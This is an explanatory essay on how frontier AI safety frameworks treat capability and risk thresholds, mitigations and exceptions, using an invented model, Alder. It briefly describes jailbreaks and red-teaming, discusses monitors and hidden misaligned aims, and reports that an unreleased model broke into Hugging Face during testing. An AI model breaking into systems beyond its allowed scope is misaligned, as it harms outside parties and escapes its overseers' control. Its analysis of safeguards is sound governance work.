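# Whether Mitigations Can Justify Deploying an AI Model That Crosses a Risk Threshold

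## What are risk thresholds, mitigations and exceptions?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the severe harm their models could do. In its framework, a company names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and says what it will do when a model reaches one of them. Usually it promises mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. The companies mostly call these safeguards. A company may train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse, or guard the model's files against theft. People disagree about whether such measures can make a dangerous model safe enough to release.

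METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All twelve describe mitigations for deployment. Nine state conditions under which they would halt a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

### One model, from test to release

Alder is an invented model whose developer has adopted an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay it until mitigations Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains this kind of rule in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For Alder, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

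The developer first has to find out whether Alder can do that. The ideal experiment would give talented amateurs basic equipment and access to Alder, give a second group the same equipment without Alder, and count how many in each group produced the weapon. Nobody can safely run this experiment. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties using a harmless organism, but those trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on simpler tests, such as biology and chemistry questions. Answering questions is much easier than building a weapon, so if Alder does badly, the developer can reasonably conclude that it is far from the threshold, but a good result means only that this test can no longer rule the danger out.

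Testers also need to see Alder at its most capable. A model may look harmless because nobody prompted it well or gave it the right tools, and refusal training can hide its capabilities. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a list of possible practices for AI companies, therefore includes giving outside evaluators a version of the model without its safety mitigations.

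Suppose Alder does well. Its developer can't show that the model falls short of the threshold, so it treats Alder as having crossed it and turns to mitigations. It trains Alder to refuse dangerous requests, adds a second model to block suspicious conversations, and tightens security around the weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Each measure addresses a known weakness. Users can "jailbreak" a model, which means writing prompts that get around its refusals, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

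A red team, a group whose job is to break the protections, then spends some weeks trying to extract weapons advice. The team succeeds twice, the developer patches both holes, and it fails on its next attempt. A single trick might still fool both Alder and the model that screens its conversations, particularly if the developer built one from the other. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for one fault that defeats several protections at once.

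The danger left after all this is the residual risk. The developer's staff present their evidence that it is small enough, perhaps as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Executives then decide whether to approve internal deployment (use by the company's own engineers), external deployment (release to customers and the public), or neither. If the company instead published the weights, users could remove the model's refusals and the company could never recall the files.

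### Over one threshold and under another

A capability threshold is a described level of ability, which developers measure without mitigations. Alder crossed one in testing and was still over it on release day, because nothing the developer did after the tests made it less able. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds: High, for abilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could create a kind of threat with no precedent. A risk threshold instead limits how likely and how severe the harm can be, so mitigations can bring a model under it.

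Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

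Suppose Alder's developer sets a risk threshold under which releasing the model must not add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack with mass casualties. The developer's analysts estimate that Alder without protections would add one in 5,000, which is twenty times the limit. They then estimate that the mitigations would prevent 98% of the attacks that Alder would otherwise make possible. That reduces the added chance to one in 250,000, which is within the limit. Alder is therefore over the capability threshold but, with its mitigations, under the risk threshold. These numbers are made up, and a real developer would struggle to defend any of them.

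Even without mitigations, a model can cross one of the two thresholds and not the other. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people would use a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. An ability that hardly anybody wants to abuse may pose little risk, while a model just short of the capability threshold may pose much more if its developer offers it to everyone and connects it to powerful tools.

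In principle, then, the risk threshold is the better guide, but the risk is hard to estimate. AI has caused few disasters to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The right level for a risk threshold is also an open question, and METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison that there was no consensus on how much risk is acceptable.

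OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, blurred the distinction between risk and capability by using "risk thresholds" for what were really capability levels. One kind of mitigation also blurs it. If a developer manages to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, the model's ability falls along with the risk, whereas refusals, monitoring and security don't change its ability.

### From a proposal to the Seoul commitments

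METR, then called ARC Evals, brought the idea to AI in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer specify which dangerous abilities its current protections can handle, and stop scaling up or deploying when its models exceed those limits. From the start, the proposal allowed mitigations to justify release, as METR illustrated with biological weapons. If a developer could not reliably prevent users from getting help with such weapons, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even inside the company. If it could prevent that, and could also keep the weights from terrorists, it could continue deploying a model that might be very useful to medicine.

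Anthropic published the first policy of this type on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A month later, the UK government set out a sequence of steps for the companies it had invited to its AI Safety Summit: set risk thresholds, commit to specific mitigations at each one, reassess the residual risk once those mitigations are in place, and prepare to pause if the mitigations are not in place. The government said it was not mandating any of these steps.

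The idea became a shared promise in May 2024, at a summit in South Korea. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May with sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and France's Mistral AI. Four more joined later. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the full text, and its key phrases match those quoted in the UK government's press release.

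The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would continue to develop and deploy a model that crossed a threshold only if they assessed that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below it. "In the extreme", if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". At the same summit, governments announced a plan to identify levels of risk that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations" (quoted in Koessler et al.).

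On its face, this settles the question in principle. A company may deploy a dangerous model if the mitigations are adequate, and otherwise it may not. But the company itself assesses the residual risk, and the text doesn't define "adequately". The signatories may also define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment. No refusal training will bring Alder below a capability threshold, so a company that sets only capability thresholds can't literally keep "residual risks" below them. It has to argue that the mitigations attached to the threshold reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which requires some notion of acceptable risk, written down or not.

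Compliance has been uneven. Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear in METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. Other signatories, such as IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents by then. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is one of the ten, but METR does not count it among the companies with conditions for halting deployment or development.

### Why developers fix the line early

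If Alder's developer had no framework, it would have to decide whether one in 250,000 is a small risk after paying for the training run and announcing a launch date, with a rival a month away from releasing something similar. Under that pressure the risk would look small, and so would one in 25,000. Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, as Koessler and colleagues put it, and fixing a limit before they know the estimate keeps them from doing so. Setting the limit early also lets the developer's security and safety teams learn years ahead what they'll have to build, and people who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

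Even when the limit is fixed, a company that wants to release a model can still push its risk estimate down instead. Koessler and colleagues concede that their own proposal gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and they suggest that regulators verify the figures or require outside assessors.

Deciding early also means deciding with less information. A developer that commits in 2023 to particular protections for its 2026 models may pick the wrong ones, so the UK government expected companies to refine their thresholds from time to time. This is sensible, but it also gives companies room to loosen their rules.

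People therefore disagree about how binding such a promise is. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written for the third version of Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky (2026) admitted that the earlier versions had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", though the company could always revise them. One critic replied that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Strictly speaking the critic is right, but a public rule still has some force because breaking it harms the company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's pledge to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate mitigations. METR never expected voluntary promises to be more than a first step, and said in 2023 that they would be insufficient.

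### Four ways over the line

If the red team in the Alder example instead keeps getting past the safeguards, the developer can hold the model back or release it in one of four ways.

The developer can improve the protections until they meet the requirement. This is an offset in the strict sense, because the developer accepts that the model is dangerously capable and argues that mitigations have made it safe enough to release. A red team can test that argument and may refute it. The argument means more when the requirement is exact. If a framework requires only "appropriate" protections, the developer can declare almost any set of them sufficient.

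The developer can invoke an exception, which permits it to proceed without meeting a requirement. METR's 2023 proposal allowed for one. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it found the risk from its rivals' continued scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of preventing it. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. The marginal-risk clause is a milder provision that lets a developer lower its requirements because a competitor's model already poses a similar risk. Both provisions are justified by what other companies are doing, and neither makes Alder any safer.

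Or it can change the framework, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund say the company could pause and fall behind its rivals, keep the pledge and use its escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. That's a fair defence of the revision, but it has no bearing on the risk from a particular model, which stays the same even if the model failed the old rule and passes the new one.

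Finally, the developer can interpret the rule so that it does not apply. It might argue that Alder has memorised answers to questions like those in the test and does not give an amateur a "substantial" chance of success, or that use by only the company's engineers is not "deployment". Such arguments can be honest and are sometimes correct, but the developer has an incentive to favour the lenient interpretation. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave as a reason for its 2026 revision that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the higher thresholds, because doing so would trigger very costly mitigations or even a pause.

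The usual remedy is to write thresholds so specifically that several evaluators with the same information would reach the same finding, as both the UK government and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommend. Developers can also set the trigger well below the point of danger, so that a borderline result still counts. Both are hard to do while the tests are as crude as the ones used on Alder. Of the four ways, deciding that a model never reached the threshold is the hardest for an outsider to catch, because it may leave only a sentence in a report of test results. A developer that openly invokes an exception or rewrites its framework leaves a document for others to criticise.

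## Is a threshold a stop or a signal to add mitigations?

Alder's developer could follow either of two rules when the model crosses a capability threshold. A fixed stop forbids the developer from releasing Alder, however good the mitigations are. A trigger requires the developer to add mitigations and allows release once it judges them good enough.

The thresholds set by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are mostly triggers for adding mitigations rather than fixed stops. Some are worded like prohibitions, but "do not release the model if you cannot mitigate the risk" permits the same releases as "release the model once you have mitigated the risk". The commitments from the Seoul summit take the first form. The companies' frameworks differ in how much the developer has to decide in advance, and in what it must do if its mitigations fall short.

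### OpenAI's change of rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, once before mitigations and once after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. OpenAI could therefore still deploy a model that scored high before mitigations if they lowered its score to medium, even though the rule resembled a fixed stop in setting a maximum score.

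The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has only two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI now measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools and settings available, so refusal training can't bring a model back below a threshold. OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

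OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no operational part in its work. That is a little odd, since "medium" had been the highest level at which a model could be deployed, though "below high" would have meant the same thing. The larger change is that a model no longer has to reach a particular score after mitigation.

In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed" approach and replaces it with an assessment of each safeguard. It doesn't explain the flaw, but the Alder example shows what can go wrong. Suppose Alder answers 80 of 100 test questions about growing and spreading a pathogen. Its developer trains it to refuse such questions and runs the test again, and Alder answers three. The new score can understate the danger, because the test consists of blunt questions, which refusal training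 teaches a model to recognise. A competent attacker would disguise the request, for example as vaccine research, or look for a jailbreak, and might still get most of the 80 answers.

A retest also doesn't measure protections outside the model. Checking customers' identities, banning suspicious accounts within the hour and guarding the weights well may improve safety more than refusal training does, but these measures don't change the model's answers on the test. So the 2023 method could overrate refusals and leave out other protections.

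Under version 2, OpenAI starts from the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm. It chooses safeguards for each, then decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. It might measure refusals by how much effort expert red-teamers need to get past them, and monitoring by the share of harmful requests it catches or the time the company takes to patch a new jailbreak. Testers might also count how many accounts they can open undetected.

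OpenAI's staff put the results in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews it and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because they can reuse those built for earlier models. The hardest decision therefore comes with the first model to cross a given threshold.

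*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how much assurance they must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This complaint is fair. OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months, but the framework has no comparable figure for when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

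The specific requirements at High also differ by type of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI lists security controls and safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cyberattacks, it adds safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it lists only security controls, which would protect the model's weights. It lists no safeguard specific to releasing a model that is as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career research engineer, though the general rule about minimising severe risk would still apply.

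### A halt with an exit

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical for all three dangers until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This comes closest to a fixed stop, and in one respect it's stricter than a ban on release, because it also applies inside the laboratory. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard and then meeting it, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the standard first.

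In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had one. In May 2026, when it announced a separate document on legal compliance, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI was thus working out what a Critical model needed when it already had one, which setting rules in advance should prevent.

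One of the new requirements is much more specific than "sufficiently minimize". According to Constantin, OpenAI now has to run monitoring that samples every token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes) during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. An auditor could check compliance by finding out whether the monitor was running, but that wouldn't show whether it catches enough.

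By November OpenAI had extended the trigger to the whole life of a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. At each stage the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A trigger can therefore keep a model off the market for as long as the company finds the protections insufficient.

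### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's second policy also treated a threshold as a signal to add mitigations, but it required the company to specify more of them in advance. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It called its sets of measures AI Safety Level Standards, or ASL Standards. According to Williams and Freund, each capability level in the original design had a corresponding set of mitigations, and Anthropic pledged to pause if it didn't have adequate ones in place before reaching the next level.

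If Alder had belonged to Anthropic in 2025, the company would therefore have had to check which standard Alder's abilities called for and whether it had met that standard. It would still have had to judge what counted as "acceptable". But the consequence of a missing safeguard would have been known, and an employee who thought the company was about to release Alder too early could have pointed to a sentence in the policy.

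Version 3, which dropped that pledge, relies much more on explanation. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety plans, and Risk Reports, some of which go to external reviewers. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The notes on the ASL Standards are now in an appendix, and a separate appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, with the same main parts.

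Thresholds still matter under this policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records new versions of two, for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. But the report reads more like an argument than a checklist. On the danger of a model with hidden aims of its own, Anthropic argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and separately that if it has, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can dispute either claim, but it would be hard to say what finding would have obliged the company to withdraw a model.

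*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 post on the blog thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3 of Anthropic's policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a detailed public argument reveals more of the company's reasoning than a statement that it has met its own standard. Both may be right, because the new policy gives outsiders more reasoning to examine but fewer commitments to enforce.

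### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind doesn't treat its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as stops. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google considers a model that has reached none of them acceptable for release as far as severe risk goes. If a model has reached one, Google writes a safety case and reviews it before deployment.

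Google's conditions for accepting a model that crosses a misuse threshold are loose. It will deem the model acceptable "if, for example", its deployment mitigations have reduced the risk to an "appropriate level proportionate to the risk" and its weights are secure enough. The words "for example" leave room for other grounds, and "proportionate to the risk" doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and it describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". It also considers how widely it will release the model and what competitors' models can already do.

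Google does not make its deployment mitigations a condition of further development, and it has no counterpart to OpenAI's halt at Critical. For misuse, the mitigations apply only to external deployment, while for models that could speed up AI research they also apply to large-scale internal deployment. Google's tests have "alert thresholds" set to go off before a model reaches the dangerous level, and an alert leads to a response plan. For misalignment, where a model might itself undermine human control, Google calls its levels exploratory and attaches no explicit acceptance criteria to them.

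Meta's 2025 framework had the most explicit stop. If a model reached "critical", the highest risk level, Meta would stop developing it unless the danger could be mitigated. Successful mitigation could therefore still allow release.

The 2026 successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, starts with the condition for proceeding. If a model would substantially contribute to a scenario that could end in catastrophe, Meta would develop or deploy it once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". The framework keeps separate measures for a critical model whose risk Meta can't mitigate.

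Meta assesses a model's risk separately from the effect of its mitigations. Its evaluators usually test a version without safety mitigations, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign it a risk level, which determines the measures required before any deployment. Meta then assesses the residual risk, and either executive can approve the release or ask for more work. Meta can run small trials on a percentage of users based on a preliminary assessment. If that assessment shows materially more risk than earlier ones did, Meta must add sufficient mitigations before the trial begins.

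xAI (2026), in a framework that took effect on 30 June, gives the shortest rule. The company will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if the systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable", with a margin of safety. Read quickly, this is the strictest rule of the five, because it covers every stage and allows no release at an unacceptable risk. But xAI itself determines what is acceptable. The steps it lists for getting there are limiting some functions to trusted customers, adding controls for particular kinds of user, and going through the assessment again. Giving up on a model is not on the list, though the rule would require it if nothing else worked.

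| Framework | What sets off the rule | What the developer must do | Does any level forbid release outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A score above medium | Reduce the score to medium or below before deployment | No, because mitigations can lower the score |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | Ability that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment | No |
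| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Ability that creates an unprecedented kind of threat | "Halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard | Only until OpenAI sets and meets the standard |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Capability of causing catastrophic harm | Have measures in place that keep the risk acceptable | No, but Anthropic must wait for the measures |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds for AI research, novel weapons and other dangers | Assess and explain the risk in a Risk Report | No, and no general pledge to pause |
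| Google, version 3.0 | A Critical Capability Level | Review a safety case before external deployment, and secure the weights | No |
| Meta, 2025 | "Critical" risk that Meta can't mitigate | Stop development | Yes, while the risk remains unmitigated |
| Meta, version 2 | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Validate the safeguards first | Not if Meta can mitigate the risk |
| xAI, June 2026 | Systemic risk above an acceptable level | Reduce the risk before proceeding | No level of capability does |

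None of these rules lists an ability so dangerous that no mitigation could justify release. The companies have all chosen to treat thresholds as some form of trigger for mitigations. They have an obvious commercial reason to do so, but that doesn't mean they chose wrongly.

### Would a fixed stop be easier to enforce?

An outsider would need to know only whether Alder crossed the threshold and whether the company released it to tell if the developer had broken a fixed stop. Under a trigger, the outsider also has to judge how skilled the red team was, how often the monitor misses something, and whether the company thought of the right attacks. The company holds most of the evidence. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on High models, but it may summarise or redact that information to protect its intellectual property or for safety.

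A fixed stop also leaves less to bargain over. It would remove the reason for a meeting held a week before Alder's launch, while the red team is still getting past its safeguards. At such a meeting, one person might propose another filter, another might suggest starting with business customers, and a third might offer to double the number of staff who review flagged conversations. Each proposal is reasonable and reduces the risk, so the group approves a model it would have rejected that morning. The approval may even be right, but nobody could say exactly which proposal made the difference.

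The best argument for treating a threshold as a signal to add mitigations is that a stop would only move the bargaining earlier, to the meeting about Alder's test results, because deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI makes that decision through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and test scores are only part of that evidence. Staff will be most tempted to decide that Alder falls just short of the threshold when crossing it means giving up the entire product. If crossing it only means adding some safeguards, they can more easily treat a borderline model as dangerous.

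I would expect this effect to be real, but Astra is some evidence against it.

OpenAI published its warning within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, even though its framework required a halt at that level. But OpenAI could lift that halt itself, so the episode doesn't show how candid a company would be if a warning would lead to a permanent ban.

A fixed stop and a trigger for mitigations both fail if the developer doesn't notice the ability. When one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, the new monitoring was not running on it. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A fixed stop would have missed the model for the same reason. The usual precaution is to set the threshold early, which favors triggers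 because an early trigger gives some harmless models protections they don't need, while an early stop keeps those models off the market.

### What a fixed stop gives up

Dangerous capabilities are often useful. A model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including the capabilities it tracks as dangerous. Suppose Alder could shorten the search for a new vaccine by years, and its developer estimates that, with mitigations, it is under the risk threshold. If that estimate is right, a fixed stop would delay the vaccine to avoid a risk that the developer had already decided to tolerate.

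The decision then depends on the estimate of how well the mitigations work. Without protections, Alder's risk would be twenty times the limit, so the mitigations have to prevent at least 95% of the attacks. The developer believes they prevent 98%. If the true figure is 80%, the added risk is four times the limit, and the developer has released a model it should have withheld. An error of that size is plausible when the evidence is a few weeks of red-teaming. A supporter of fixed stops can accept that mitigations could make some dangerous models safe but argue that nobody can yet identify those models reliably enough.

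The answer seems to depend mainly on how well developers can measure mitigations. If they could do so as well as engineers measure the strength of a beam, there would be little reason for a fixed stop. The worse the measurements are, the more sense it makes not to rely on them, particularly when a mistake would be permanent. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, because the developer can't undo it. Even then, Google doesn't forbid release, and it may accept a lower level of security for the weights of a model over a threshold if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

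Triggers also give companies a reason to improve their protections. A developer that invents a much better monitor may then be able to sell Alder, whereas under a fixed stop it still couldn't and would earn nothing from the monitor. A supporter of stops could reasonably reply that the rule can have a review date, so that better monitors eventually count. But the stop then works like a trigger, only more slowly, and someone still has to judge when the monitors are good enough.

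If one company stops and its competitors don't, customers may move to a rival with weaker protections. Google similarly says of its own framework that some mitigations reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. This is a good argument against expecting one company to stop alone, but a much weaker one against a stop that applies to everyone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would let regulators block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, where they found the risk unacceptable. Such a stop would still depend on a judgement about risk, but regulators would make that judgement instead of the developer.

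The same article gives an example of a company's judgement erring on the side of caution. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before starting. But no outsider could have demanded the delay, or could object if the company set a lower standard next time.

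### Making a trigger harder to bend

A developer can reduce the discretion in a trigger by setting the pass mark before it sees the test results. Alder's developer might write into its framework that twenty specialists, with two months and full access to the product, must fail to obtain workable instructions for a weapon. If they succeed, the company doesn't release Alder until it has repaired the protections and a new team has failed. An outside auditor could check this rule almost as easily as a fixed stop, and the developer could still release a well-protected model.

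OpenAI sets a level that each safeguard must reach, but it does this when it selects safeguards for a particular deployment, when it may already know which levels it can meet. Putting the levels in the framework would avoid this problem, but it would commit the company to tests that may be out of date when the model arrives. For example, having twenty specialists type questions would be a poor test of a model that attacks computer systems on its own. One compromise is for the company to set the pass mark after it has chosen the safeguards but before the red team begins, and to give it to an outside reviewer, so that the company can adapt the test to the model but can't change it to fit the result.

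A company could also use both designs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is a trigger that would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing beyond each successive capability threshold. The second is closer to a fixed stop, with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI proposes these limits because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. On that view, some models should not be built, whatever safeguards are available at the time, a position found in none of the frameworks in the table.

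OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity suits a fixed limit because it leaves less room for argument than an assessment of whether a model could help a terrorist. But it is a cruder guide to danger, since two models with the same perplexity can pose very different risks if only one has internet access. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. It accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, and it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

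## When may a developer proceed without the mitigations its framework requires?

Some frameworks let a developer lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable model with hardly any protection. If that happened before Alder's safeguards were ready, anyone who wanted help with a weapon could use the rival's model instead, so holding Alder back might achieve little. Developers have also written exceptions for emergencies, made promises that depend on what competitors do, and changed their rules shortly before a release.

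### When a rival has gone first

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a type of danger if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The risk of severe harm would then rise whatever OpenAI did, and its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

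The clause doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company. It also has no expiry date, so the lower requirement could stay in force after the rival repaired its safeguards. The rival's model must have reached High or Critical, but it doesn't have to be as capable as OpenAI's.

Confirming the facts would be difficult too. OpenAI could test which requests a rival's model refuses, as any customer could, but it would struggle to find out how well the rival monitors conversations or how quickly it bans suspicious accounts. If OpenAI overlooked those protections, it might lower its own safeguards too far.

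A day after OpenAI published the framework, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter statement of this policy, in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause requires OpenAI to stay above the rival's level of protection, while the shorter statement, read alone, seems to permit matching it.

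But rivals can affect OpenAI's decision even if it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, OpenAI's estimate of the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group could therefore accept OpenAI's existing safeguards partly because a competitor's are weak. OpenAI would then not need to lower its requirements, so it would have no change to announce.

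OpenAI does fix the baseline when it measures capability. To decide whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A developer using such a baseline can't cite a new rival that gives the same help as evidence that Alder is below the capability threshold. The rival matters only when the developer decides how much protection Alder needs.

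Anthropic's second policy had a similar exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another company passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding little risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the other company, a promise OpenAI later made.

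Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets conditions for defending a decision to proceed partly on the grounds that other companies' systems pose risks anyway. The conditions apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and mitigations with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out any benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role", both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company, must approve the report.

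Anthropic therefore has a stricter approval process than OpenAI but a looser limit on the result. It could in principle proceed with weaker protections than a rival's if it explained why and obtained the approvals, although it separately plans to keep its existing protections against biological misuse.

Google takes competitors' models into account when it assesses its own. Meta and xAI have no marginal-risk clause, but Meta's first framework came close to having one, because its main test for a dangerous model was whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could hardly do that if a competitor's model would serve just as well. In April 2026 Meta changed the test to whether the model would "substantially contribute", which a model can do even when others would contribute as much.

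Meta makes a different kind of exception, for security. If a model reaches its critical level, Meta promises tighter control over access to the weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its security commitment at the lower, "high" level has no such qualification. Taken literally, this lets Meta accept weaker protection, on grounds of cost, for the models it considers most dangerous.

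### How small additions become a large risk

The case for a marginal-risk clause is strongest when malicious users can switch models. Without protections, Alder would add one in 5,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. But if the rival's unprotected model already offers the same help to the same people, releasing Alder too may barely change that chance. Withholding Alder would then delay its vaccine research and prevent very few attacks.

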